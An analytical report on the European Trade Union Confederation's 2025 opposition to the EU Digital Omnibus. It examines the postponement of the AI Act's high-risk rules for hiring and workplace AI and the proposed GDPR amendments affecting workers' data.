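# The European Trade Union Confederation's opposition to the EU Digital Omnibus and the delay of high-risk AI rules

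## What the Commission proposed and what the ETUC said in 2025

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to European Union laws on artificial intelligence (AI), data, privacy and cybersecurity. One of its two bills postponed the strictest duties in the AI Act, including those for software that employers use to hire and manage people. The other amended the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. On 28 November the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) called on the Commission to withdraw the whole package.

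### The ETUC

Trade unions founded the ETUC in 1973. The ETUC's *Organisation and people* now lists 94 national union confederations in 42 countries as members, along with ten European federations, each covering a sector such as education or transport. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, puts total membership at 45 million. A congress sets general policy every four years. Between congresses, an Executive Committee of member organisations meets four times a year and can adopt joint positions. An elected secretariat runs daily business. The ETUC also has a research centre, the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), whose authors do not set ETUC policy.

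In EU law the ETUC is a social partner, one of the organisations of workers and employers that the Commission must consult before it proposes social legislation. Eurofound's *Representativeness of the social partners in European cross-industry social dialogue* (2023) identified four such organisations as the most representative across industries, and the ETUC was the only one on the workers' side. That status mattered less for the AI bill than it would have for a labour law, because the duty to consult applies to social policy. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), written for the European Parliament's research service, explains that the Commission based the bill on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which covers single-market measures.

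### The AI Act and the GDPR

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. It bans a few uses, imposes light duties or none on most systems, and places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product such as a machine (Annex I of the Act) or because its use appears on a list (Annex III). The list includes software that screens job applications, informs decisions on promotion or dismissal, or monitors and evaluates workers' performance. The provider, the company that develops such a system and places it on the market, must manage its risks, check the data used to develop it, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, for example an employer, must assign competent staff to oversee the system and tell workers before using it on them. These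 duties were due to apply to employment systems from 2 August 2026.

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers almost any handling of information about an identifiable person, including at work. An organisation needs a legal ground to use such data. It must collect the data only for stated purposes, and only as much as those purposes require. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, religion and trade union membership. People can ask to see what data an organisation holds about them. The regulation also restricts decisions made by software alone. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as contractual necessity and explicit consent. Article 88 allows national laws and collective agreements to add more specific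 rules for employees' data.

### The proposals of 19 November 2025

The AI omnibus, COM(2025) 836, would have delayed the high-risk rules by up to 16 months for uses such as employment. It would also have ended the duty of providers and deployers to make sure their staff understand AI. Governments and the Commission would have promoted such knowledge instead. A provider that judged its own system not to be high-risk, because it performs only a narrow or procedural task, would no longer have had to enter it in a public EU database. The Commission's AI Office would have supervised some systems centrally, including those inside very large online platforms.

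The Data omnibus, COM(2025) 837, was broader. Its full title lists seven laws to amend, including the GDPR, and four to repeal. The EESC (2026), the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups, reproduced the title in its opinion.

The Commission's stated aim was to reduce paperwork while keeping the same level of protection. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) estimated that businesses could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 and promised GDPR changes "without lowering data protection standards". The European Commission's *Digital Package* (2025), a factsheet from the same month, attributes the €5 billion to the Digital Omnibus alone. The estimate for a separate proposal on digital business wallets was much larger, at €150 billion a year. The Commission also had a practical reason for the delay. The technical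 standards that companies were supposed to follow did not yet exist, and many governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their supervisory authorities, as Armangau reported for Euronews in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*.

Most of the expected savings from the AI bill would come from other measures. Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year, including €222.75 million from dropping the staff-training duty and between €68 million and €204 million from the delay. The Commission did no separate impact assessment for the bill, arguing that the amendments were technical.

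### The press release of 28 November 2025

The ETUC's reply, *Commission must respect EU rule-making rather than bowing to Silicon Valley* (2025), is about 300 words long, and half of it quotes Isabelle Schömann, then an ETUC deputy general secretary. It contains checkable statements about the bills, forecasts, and judgements about motive.

It opens by calling the package "the largest rollback of digital rights in EU history". The ETUC gave no basis for the comparison, and 127 organisations had already warned of the "biggest rollback" in an open letter before the Commission published its proposals, as Amnesty International's *Joint statement* records. Few earlier measures are comparable, since the EU has built up most of its digital rights law within the past decade. One is the Data Retention Directive of 2006, which made telecoms companies store records of everyone's calls and messages until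 the EU's Court of Justice annulled it in 2014. The ETUC's description is reasonable if the measure is the number of protective laws the Digital Omnibus would reopen at once. Whether the package would also have taken away the most protection is a matter of judgement, and in November 2025 it was still only a proposal.

The ETUC said the proposal would water down the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those in workplaces, with later implementation and less oversight. The proposal would indeed have delayed the rules, and the claim about oversight is partly right. Without registration, outsiders would find it harder to notice a provider that had wrongly exempted itself. Even the EESC, which broadly supported the AI omnibus, wanted providers to register or notify such decisions. The AI Office's new role would strengthen oversight, though it concerns large platforms and general-purpose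 models more than ordinary personnel software. "Watered down" is the least precise part of the claim, because employment would have stayed on the high-risk list and the central duties on providers and deployers would still have applied, but later.

The passage on the GDPR is harder to test because it names no article. The ETUC wrote of a series of exemptions that would open the way to invasive tracking and profiling, reduce safeguards for sensitive data and weaken transparency. The text of the Data omnibus would loosen several GDPR rules, but the ETUC was also predicting what companies would then do, and that prediction contradicts the Commission's promise of unchanged standards. ETUCE, the federation of teachers' unions and one of the ETUC's ten federations, had already published nearly the same sentence about schools in *Stop the Rollback* (2025) on 19 November. Its version was more cautious,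 saying that the exemptions "could enable" tracking and profiling, while the ETUC wrote that they "would pave the way" for it.

Schömann predicted, without giving figures, that none of the proposals would strengthen competitiveness. The Commission's estimate of €5 billion in administrative savings is weak evidence against that prediction. Spread over four years, it comes to €1.25 billion a year, less than 0.01% of the EU's annual output of around €18 trillion. That is still a saving, however, and the Commission also expected AI companies to gain from better access to data.

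She added in the release, without explaining how, that the package would weaken the resilience of the internal market. The ETUC (2025) had argued more fully in its strategy against deregulation, adopted in June, that common rules give companies certainty and fair competition, and that where lawmakers weaken or delay them, national courts fill the gaps in different ways. This argument is reasonable against repeal but weaker against a delay, because companies would also face uncertainty if they had to meet the high-risk duties before the standards were finished. SMEunited, which represents small firms, asked for the deadlines to be linked to the standards for that reason.

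The charge of yielding to the United States appears in both the headline and the first paragraph. The Commission did face pressure. AFP's *EU moves to delay 'high-risk' AI rules, cut cookie banners* (2025) described powerful pushback from the Trump administration, and Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) linked the delay to objections from large technology companies. ETUCE put the technology industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels at €151 million a year. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay and asked for more.

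None of this shows that American pressure caused the proposal. AFP also reported complaints from European businesses and governments, and the Commission denied yielding to outside pressure. In October 2025, the heads of EU governments had called for quick simplification of digital law. The ETUC did not cite any document or meeting that would distinguish American influence from European influence. American pressure is a plausible part of the explanation, but the ETUC did not prove that it was the whole explanation.

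The ETUC then made a political demand that the Commission withdraw the whole package and respect the process that produced the existing laws. The package included a single entry point for reporting cybersecurity incidents, to which the ETUC raised no objection. The ETUC asked instead for changes to competition policy and for investment in technology. The Commission went ahead, and the AI omnibus has been in force since the end of July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to EUROGIP's *The European Trade Union Confederation's position on the adoption of the Omnibus* (2026).

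### The Ombudsman's finding

The only outside evidence in the release is a finding by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Directly after its opening accusation against the Digital Omnibus, the ETUC wrote that the day before, the Ombudsman had found that "the current approach amounts to maladministration".

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, had not examined the Digital Omnibus. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) covers three earlier sets of proposals: the weakening of the EU's corporate due diligence directive (part of the first omnibus package, Omnibus I), the bills against migrant smuggling, and changes to the Common Agricultural Policy. She opened the last of the three inquiries in June 2025, five months before the Digital Omnibus appeared. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman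 points to procedural shortcomings in Commission's drafting* dates her announcement to 27 November and lists the same three sets of proposals.

In each case the Commission had called its proposal urgent and skipped steps that its own Better Regulation rules prescribe, such as impact assessments and public consultations. Anjinho found that the Commission had interpreted urgency too broadly, had not properly justified it to the public and had kept poor records of its reasons. For Omnibus I, Commission departments had less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the draft, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudsman finds maladministration in how Commission prepared urgent legislative proposals*. The Commission replied that the Better Regulation rules are not legally binding.

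The ETUC's phrase "the current approach" is partly defensible, because it can mean the Commission's habit of legislating fast, and Anjinho's recommendations concern future urgent proposals in general. The AI omnibus fits that description in part, since it too lacked an impact assessment. But the Commission defended the omission by calling the changes technical rather than urgent, and it had held a call for evidence from 16 September to 14 October 2025, so an inquiry into the Digital Omnibus would have had to weigh different arguments. A reader of the press release would still wrongly conclude that the Ombudsman had condemned the Digital Omnibus. She closed the three cases on 23 June 2026 without extending them to it.

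### The campaign behind the release

The finding does support a complaint that the ETUC had made nine months earlier about another package. On 25 February 2025, the day before the Commission published Omnibus I, trade unionists and environmental campaigners gathered outside its headquarters in Brussels. They unfurled a banner reading "EU Omnibus: destination deregulation" and handed out mock bus tickets marked "workers denied boarding". In the ETUC's *Unions protest against Omnibus' drive towards deregulation*, Schömann accused the Commission of violating its own Better Regulation rules. Anjinho's inquiry later confirmed this for the due diligence proposal.

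Police counted 100 participants at the protest, according to The Brussels Times' *Simplification or deregulation?* (2025). The ETUC's circular, *Reminder : Join the Protest Against the Omnibus Regulation* (2025), had announced a one-hour "symbolic protest action". The protest was about corporate reporting and supply chains, not AI or data protection.

On 18 June 2025 the Executive Committee adopted a resolution that turned the protest into a general strategy. It called for EU social law to be exempt from simplification, and for a public case to be made that regulation benefits businesses as well as workers. It also criticised the Commission for emergency procedures, one-sided consultations and missing assessments of social effects. By then the Commission had proposed five omnibus packages. None was a digital package, although the fourth included a change to the GDPR for mid-sized companies.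 In a second resolution that day, the ETUC objected that the Commission had rushed out omnibuses for employers while postponing measures for workers until 2026.

The November release leaves out two parts of the June strategy. The Executive Committee had wanted the ETUC to challenge the Commission's savings estimates and compare them with the costs for workers and society, but the release contains no challenge to any figure. The Committee had also planned a taskforce on trade union proposals for "real simplification", meaning simpler procedures that do not harm workers' rights, but the release contains no proposals for simplifying any rule.

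The charge about American pressure also came from the earlier campaign. In September, before Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's annual State of the Union address, ETUC General Secretary Esther Lynch wrote to her that the EU must not let the United States or anyone else bully it into lowering social standards. The letter, *A worker-centred State of the Union* (2025), asked for a separate directive on AI at work that would keep humans in control and protect workers from algorithmic surveillance and deskilling. Much of the November text, issued within nine days of the new package's publication, applied an existing argument to it.

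As far as its news lists show, the ETUC's own case against the Digital Omnibus in 2025 consisted of one short press release, on 28 November, with no analysis of individual articles and no estimate of how many workers the changes would affect. The list that accompanies the ETUC's *Workers need strong protections from dangerous chemicals* (2025) runs from 6 October to 5 December and has no other headline on the package, but it is incomplete, since it omits the 28 November release too. A later list from the ETUC (2026), which continues to 26 February 2026, has no other headline on it either. The nearest item dates from 17 December, when the ETUC welcomed a vote in the European Parliament and asked for binding rules on AI at work in the Quality Jobs Act, a planned EU labour law. Aída Ponce Del Castillo, a researcher at the ETUI, criticised the package at greater length on 3 December in Social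 Europe's *The Digital Omnibus* (2025), but she was not writing for the confederation.

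## The case against delaying the high-risk rules for AI at work

The ETUC complained in November 2025 that the high-risk rules would take effect later. How much workers lose from the delay depends on what the rules would have required from August 2026 and how much of this is already required by other laws.

### The uses and the duties

Point 4 of Annex III, reproduced in Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, covers AI systems used in hiring and in managing workers. In hiring, these are systems that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. In management, they are systems for decisions on working terms, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance. A program that fills shifts purely by availability would probably fall outside the list. According to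 *Recital 57* of the Act, the listed uses are included because such systems may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination, for example against women or people with disabilities, and because monitoring may undermine workers' privacy.

A CV-screening tool is unlikely to qualify for the exemption for narrow or procedural tasks. The European Commission's help desk for the Act concludes that no exception applies to software that screens CVs or draws up shortlists for apprenticeships. Having a manager approve the results does not change this, because the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement alone does not alter the classification, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

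Most of the technical work falls on the provider, which must check the data for bias and build automatic logging into the system. The European Commission's *Article 26*, a page of its online edition of the Act, lists the employer's duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must keep the logs for at least six months and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

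Article 26(7), the provision that matters most to unions, requires employers to notify workers' representatives as well as the affected workers before using a high-risk system. Article 26(11) requires a similar notice to anyone the system makes or helps make decisions about, including job applicants. Neither paragraph gives anyone a right to refuse the system or negotiate over it.

After a decision, a person can invoke the right in the European Commission's *Article 86*, which requires the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the system's output that have legal or similarly significant effects which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

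### The proposed timetable

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to the products in Annex I. The Commission's proposal replaced those dates with a procedure:

1. The Commission would decide that adequate support for compliance was available, such as harmonised standards, common specifications or its own guidelines.
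2. The rules would apply six months after that decision to Annex III systems and twelve months after it to Annex I systems.
3. If the decision came too late or never came, the rules would apply anyway, on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

The longest possible delay was therefore 16 months for employment systems and 12 months for products. A decision on 1 March 2027, for example, would have brought in the employment rules on 1 September 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have affected their start date. The Commission would have had to decide by 2 February 2026 to keep the original date. Parliament and Council could not have passed the bill until long after that, so some delay was certain from the start.

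The bill set no deadline for the decision and no test of what counted as adequate. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could make the rules more complex. Niestadt reports that even CCIA, the technology lobby group, preferred fixed dates. Parliament and Council later dropped the procedure and kept only the two final dates.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the parts of the AI Act that classify systems as high-risk and set the duties of providers and deployers. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in another chapter and has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system in Annex III high-risk does not apply yet. Workers probably cannot rely on the right before December 2027, although a lawyer could argue that the list in Annex III is enough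 to identify the systems.

### A CV-screening tool bought in September 2026

Suppose a retailer buys a tool on 2 September 2026 that ranks job applications, and the vendor launched it the same week. The original timetable would have required both companies to comply with the high-risk rules from the first day, but the delay gives them until 2 December 2027, 15 months after the purchase.

| Duty missing for 15 months | Who would have had it | What applies in the meantime |
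|---|---|---|
| Managing risks and checking training data for bias | Vendor | Equality law, which binds the retailer but not usually the vendor |
| Competent oversight and six months of logs | Retailer | GDPR limits on decisions made by software alone |
| Notice to staff and their representatives | Retailer | National laws on informing and consulting staff |
| Notice to applicants | Retailer | GDPR duty to tell people how an organisation uses their data |
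| Explanation of a decision | Retailer, at the applicant's request | GDPR right of access |

The retailer is therefore already subject to substantial regulation. Gaudio and Nogarede (2025), in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, point out that the GDPR very probably covers any system that relies on workers' individual data. The same holds for applicants' data. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace also already applies. Clifford Chance's *What Does the EU AI Act Mean for Employers?* (2024) places it in the Act's first phase, which began in February 2025. An ordinary CV screener would clearly fall outside that ban, but an add-on that judged applicants' moods from recorded interviews could fall under it.

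National labour law remains in place too. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 92* confirms that employers' existing duties to inform and consult workers continue alongside the Act. Article 2(11), as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets governments adopt laws, or allow collective agreements, that are more favourable to workers. Protection therefore varies by country. Consultation laws also help existing staff more than outside applicants, the people CV screeners mainly affect.

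These laws are the weakest substitute for the high-risk rules when a manager makes the final choice. The retailer can try to avoid the GDPR's limits on automated decisions by having a manager review the ranking, but Article 86 would cover a rejection based on the ranking even if a manager signed it. The vendor's duties also have no close substitute. Equality law lets a rejected applicant sue the retailer for discrimination, but it does not require the vendor to check for bias before selling the tool.

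The gap may also last much longer than 15 months. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. The new regulation clarifies that the exemption covers the type and model, so a vendor that has lawfully sold or put into service a single unit before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements. The retailer could therefore use its tool unchanged in 2029 without giving notice under Article 26, and so could a competitor that bought the same tool that year. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

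The original Act already contained the exemption, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. If the vendor had launched the tool in 2025, the retailer might have escaped the high-risk duties even without the omnibus. The delay extends the exemption to every model launched in the following 16 months, when companies are buying a lot of AI. Vendors update such software often, and a significant redesign ends the exemption, so it may be short for many products. But it still gives vendors a reason to avoid redesigning old models. The ETUC's November release did not mention Article 111(2), although it provides the best argument for the ETUC's position, because it turns the postponement into an exemption with no end date for some systems.

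### How common algorithmic management is

Gaudio and Nogarede report that algorithmic management influences the work of 42.3% of workers in the EU. They take the figure from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, for which Eurofound interviewed more than 36,000 workers in 35 countries. They also cite a forecast that this share will be close to 50% by 2030. The available surveys do not count the workers affected by the delay, and the 42.3% is the closest figure they provide.

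Definitions differ between studies. Gaudio and Nogarede use a broad one, the automation of managerial tasks by any technique, and include surveillance that leads to no automated decision, so a GPS tracker in a delivery van would count. Annex III is narrower and covers only AI systems that serve one of its listed purposes. But the survey misses job applicants whom software has turned away, because it asks people about the jobs they have.

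Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite a Flash Eurobarometer survey from October 2026 in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies said they used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring as a current use. The figure matches Eurofound's 42% only by coincidence, because the Eurobarometer counted companies, left out the largest employers, and combined AI and algorithmic management. Managers' answers may also be unreliable. In an OECD survey that Gaudio and Nogarede discuss, 69% of employers said their algorithmic systems did not process workers' personal data, which is hard to believe of software that manages individuals.

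The surveys support the ETUC's premise that software of this kind has spread far beyond delivery and ride-hailing platforms. They cannot show that the delay harms anyone, because that would require comparing workplaces that follow the high-risk rules with workplaces that do not, and the rules have not yet applied anywhere. Aloisi and De Stefano point to a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with greater job strain and exhaustion. The monitoring may not cause the strain, since employers who monitor closely may also set harder targets. The AI Act would not cap those targets, so some of the strain would have continued under the original timetable.

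### The case for delay

On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies published an open letter calling for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the AI Act, including high-risk duties. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reports their warning that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness in AI. The Commission was not open to a general grace period then, but four months later it proposed a shorter delay for the high-risk rules. The executives had an obvious interest in the outcome, though this pressure came from European rather than American companies.

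The Commission's main argument for delay concerned harmonised standards. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. For example, the Act requires training data to be sufficiently representative, and a standard could set out how to test whether a CV screener meets that requirement. Standards are voluntary, so the law can apply without them, but each vendor would then have to work out its own test and might learn much later that an authority disagreed. That risk is greatest for small vendors with no legal department. The Commission also said that several compliance costs could exceed its original estimates, which had put the maximum for a company at €10,000, according to Niestadt.

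This argument has two weaknesses. First, the Commission's final dates would have applied even if the standards were still missing, so it accepted that the law could run without them. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, were more consistent. They asked for the rules to start one year after the standards were in place, though that could have postponed the rules indefinitely. Second, the Commission was responsible for some of the missing support. In November 2025 it was still preparing guidelines on which systems are high-risk and what deployers must do. Small and medium-sized companies that answered its call for evidence had asked for guidance and support tools rather than changes to the law.

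The lack of national authorities is a weaker reason to delay the employment rules. According to Armangau, Hanane Taidi of TIC Council, which represents companies that assess compliance, told Euronews that governments could not approve assessment bodies until those authorities existed. That is an obstacle for products that need an outside assessment, but vendors of personnel software assess their own systems. The Commission's proposal notes that, of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently matter for the designation of assessment bodies. Without an authority, workers would have had nobody to enforce the rules, but employers could still have followed them. The EU had already accepted such a gap when it started the Act's bans in February 2025, six months before governments had to name their authorities.

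### Duties that need no standards

An employer can tell its staff that software will soon evaluate them without having a technical standard. It does need to know that the software is high-risk. That may be unclear for some scheduling tools, but it is clear for CV filtering, which Annex III names. An employer in doubt could tell staff anyway with little effort.

Employers' other duties depend more on the vendor. The retailer cannot keep logs that its tool does not produce, or follow instructions that the vendor has not written. It can name a competent person to oversee the tool, but that person can do little if the vendor has not explained how the ranking works. This lack of information also limits the right to an explanation. Even a poorly informed employer, though, could tell an applicant that software ranked the application and that a manager read only the top 20.

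Missing standards therefore justify postponing the duties on design, data and accuracy. They are a weaker reason to postpone the duties on oversight and logs, and almost no reason to postpone the duties to give notice. The Commission could have proposed keeping the August 2026 date for the notice duties in Articles 26(7) and 26(11), and for the classification rules they rely on, while deferring the rest. Instead, it wrote that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared" in an impact assessment. A split timetable was such an option, and comparing it with a full delay would have shown how much employers would save and what workers would lose under each.

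Earlier notice would have helped workers modestly by letting them know that a system existed. Their unions could then have asked what data it used or bargained over it where national law allowed. In November the ETUC wanted the whole package withdrawn and did not ask for a split timetable. Withdrawal would have kept the notice duties on schedule, but it would also have started the vendors' duties in August 2026 without the standards in place.

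## The GDPR changes and workers' data

Until the high-risk rules start in December 2027, the GDPR partly protects people whom AI systems screen or evaluate at work. The Data omnibus would amend several of the provisions most important to that protection, including the right of access and the limits on decisions made by software alone. The bill is not yet law. The Council agreed its position in October 2026, as Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, and members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

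The ETUC's release of November 2025 cited no articles of the GDPR, but the Commission's original text suggests these pairings with its concerns:

| The ETUC's concern | GDPR article | Current rule | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and profiling | 4(1) | Data about anyone identifiable, directly or indirectly, is personal data | Data is personal only for an organisation that can itself identify the person |
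| Tracking and profiling | 4(38) | No definition of scientific research | A definition that includes technological development and allows commercial aims |
| Tracking and profiling | 22 | Software alone may make serious decisions only in listed cases, such as contractual necessity | Contractual necessity can apply even if a human could decide |
| Sensitive data | 9 | A ban with listed exceptions | A new exception for developing and operating AI |
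| Transparency | 12 and 15 | An organisation can refuse manifestly unfounded or excessive access requests | It could also refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection |

Much of the detailed legal case against these changes comes not from the ETUC but from Aída Ponce Del Castillo of the ETUI.

### When data about a worker is personal

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so the definition of that term in Article 4(1) determines when its other rules apply. The Commission would keep the definition and add three sentences. Under them, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another organisation can.

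Suppose a warehouse sends its software vendor the scanning times of "worker 4471" and keeps the list that links numbers to names. The scanning times would remain personal data for the warehouse, and workers would keep their rights against the warehouse. But the vendor could argue that the GDPR did not cover its copy, and use that copy to train a productivity model. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a blog post on the package's effects on workers, warns of this use of employees' data.

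Ponce Del Castillo went further in Social Europe in February 2026. She argued that when data passes through a chain of companies, each could claim that it cannot identify anyone. She called the new definition the most dangerous part of the package and wanted legislators to reject it outright. Her fear seems exaggerated for employers, who nearly always know who their workers are, but more realistic for vendors, whose models may later evaluate people at other companies.

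The Commission says it is only writing recent case law into the GDPR, above all the judgment in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). In that case the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had passed coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. Ponce Del Castillo (2026), in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards*, identifies two linked findings in the judgment. The first is that whether someone is identifiable depends on the position of the organisation concerned. The second is that if the organisation passes the data to a recipient who can identify the person, the data may become personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the organisation. She argues that the Commission adopted the first finding and left out the second.

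The omission would matter if the vendor sent the warehouse a productivity score for worker 4471. Under the Court's second finding, the score could be personal data for the vendor too, because the warehouse can look up the name. The vendor would rely on the last sentence the Commission added, under which information does not become personal for an organisation merely because "a potential subsequent recipient" can identify the person. A worker could reply that the warehouse is an actual recipient, not a potential one, but would have to win that argument in court.

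In a joint opinion in February 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU institutions, urged legislators not to adopt the new definition. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* reports that they think it goes far beyond codifying case law, and datenschutz notizen reports that they preferred to deal with the judgment through guidance. They also opposed a new Article 41a, which would let the Commission specify when coded data stops being personal for certain organisations.

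Other lawyers side with the Commission. An analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that none of the added wording is new and that it reflects both the Court's rulings and a recital already in the GDPR. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that under the judgment an organisation that shares coded data keeps its own duties, such as telling people how it uses their data. The warehouse would still have to comply with the GDPR if it hired a vendor. The Commission's claim is therefore fair for the principle that identifiability depends on who holds the data, but weak for the sentence about later recipients.

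Business groups value the change because it would clarify when the GDPR applies to coded data. Agence Europe's *Personal data* reports that in March 2026 the main business federations of Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Sweden welcomed the proposed GDPR amendments and argued that clarity and proportionality could make the regulation empowering rather than constraining. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė (2026) write in *A Digital Omnibus*, a study for Parliament's internal market committee, that the change could spare companies unnecessary compliance work when several of them handle the same data, but could also create loopholes where their technical abilities differ.

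### Research and sensitive data

The GDPR generally stops organisations from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. It treats scientific research as a compatible purpose, so a broad definition of research makes reuse easier. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) states that no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions. The Commission's definition would include research that can support innovation, such as technological development, even if it also serves a commercial interest.

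Ponce Del Castillo fears that employers could present the management of workers as research. For example, a call centre might reuse its shift records to build a tool that predicts which agents will resign. The Commission's text would limit this by also requiring research to aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing and to follow the ethical standards of its field. A private project to reduce staff turnover would probably not qualify, but one that a vendor ran with a university might. The data protection authorities welcomed the change on research, according to MediaLaws' *The EDPB and the EDPS issue a second joint opinion*. The concern about research is one of the weaker objections to the Data omnibus.

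The ETUC's complaint about sensitive data has more support in the proposed text. The Commission would add an exception for developing and operating AI to Article 9's ban on processing such data. Companies would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they could keep the data but would have to prevent it from being used to produce outputs or disclosed to third parties.

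A company that trained an AI personnel assistant on ten years of staff emails would probably include some about illnesses or strikes. If it found them afterwards, it might have to retrain the model to remove them, which it could call disproportionate. Wolters Kluwer objects that the safeguard offered in place of removal is implausible, because nobody can separate data from a model once the data has influenced its training. That is too sweeping, since a filter can stop an assistant from repeating a diagnosis, but it would be much harder to show that sickness records had no influence on how the model ranked people for promotion.

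The authorities accepted that AI developers cannot always avoid sensitive data. They wanted to limit the exception to incidental and residual data, require documented efforts to remove that data, and exclude data that users type into a system. Ponce Del Castillo, who had criticised the exception in February, wrote in July that a narrow one "may be justified in exceptional circumstances". That is more accommodating than the ETUC's call to withdraw the package.

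A separate exception would allow biometric identity checks if the data, or the means of checking it, stays under the person's sole control, such as when a fingerprint is stored only on a worker's own badge. The employer would never see the fingerprint but could still require a scan at the door every morning.

### Consent and national rules

The GDPR recognises consent only if it is freely given. A worker could in theory refuse the scan, but few people can freely refuse someone who decides on their pay, shifts and contract. Employers can also press workers informally by expecting everyone to use the system. Consent is therefore weak protection at work, and workers depend more on rules that bind the employer regardless of what workers have signed.

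A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests, without consent, to process personal data when developing and operating AI (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals*, 2025). In return, the Commission's text would give people an unconditional right to object. Using that right would be riskier for employees than for customers, because employees would have to send the objection to their own employer.

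Article 88 would still let countries protect employees' data with more specific rules. A country could, for instance, require an employer to reach an agreement with its works council before monitoring staff. But in a comparison of ten EU countries published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, Gaudio and Nogarede found that these national rules take very different approaches and have added to legal fragmentation. They also found that the GDPR matters most where labour law is weak, for example for platform workers whom the law treats as independent contractors. A weaker GDPR would therefore hurt a self-employed courier more than an employee with a strong works council.

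One of the Commission's changes could help workers. The EDPB would draw up EU-wide lists of data uses that require a prior impact assessment, in place of national lists. Wolters Kluwer welcomes this change for employment but concludes that only labour law can protect workers properly.

### Access requests

People do not have to give a reason for an access request under Article 15. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a patient could obtain a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against the dentist. The Commission's amendment to Article 12 would let an organisation refuse a request, or charge a fee, if the person abused the right for purposes "other than the protection of their data". The organisation would only need reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive.

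This would affect the right of access, which workers use to collect evidence for labour disputes, especially in countries where no procedure makes the other side disclose documents. Gaudio and Nogarede's study for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung found that it is one of the few GDPR rights that are well enforced at work. In the first Italian case in which a court recognised a platform worker as an employee, the worker had obtained some of the evidence through an access request.

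Employers have a reasonable complaint too. A dismissed manager might demand every email that names him, mainly to pressure the company into settling to avoid the cost of the search. But the Commission's wording could apply to the Italian worker as well as the manager, since both wanted something other than data protection. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė note that organisations would have to infer a person's motive, which makes the rule hard to apply fairly.

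EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported clearer rules on abuse but objected to this definition. According to Addleshaw Goddard, they wanted the test to be whether the person making the request had an abusive intention, because the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights. That test would address the employers' complaint with much less harm to workers, since the company could resist the manager's request without endangering the worker's.

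The Commission also proposed to exempt some organisations from giving people a privacy notice when collecting data from them directly. This would matter less for algorithmic management, because the exemption would cover only activities that are not data-intensive and would not apply if the organisation passed the data to others or used it for automated decisions. The change to access requests best supports the ETUC's claim about transparency. In October 2025, before the package appeared, ETUC Confederal Secretary Tea Jarc told Euronews (2025) that some algorithms were collecting mental health data and that platforms tracked workers after they logged off. An access request is one of the few ways a worker could confirm such practices.

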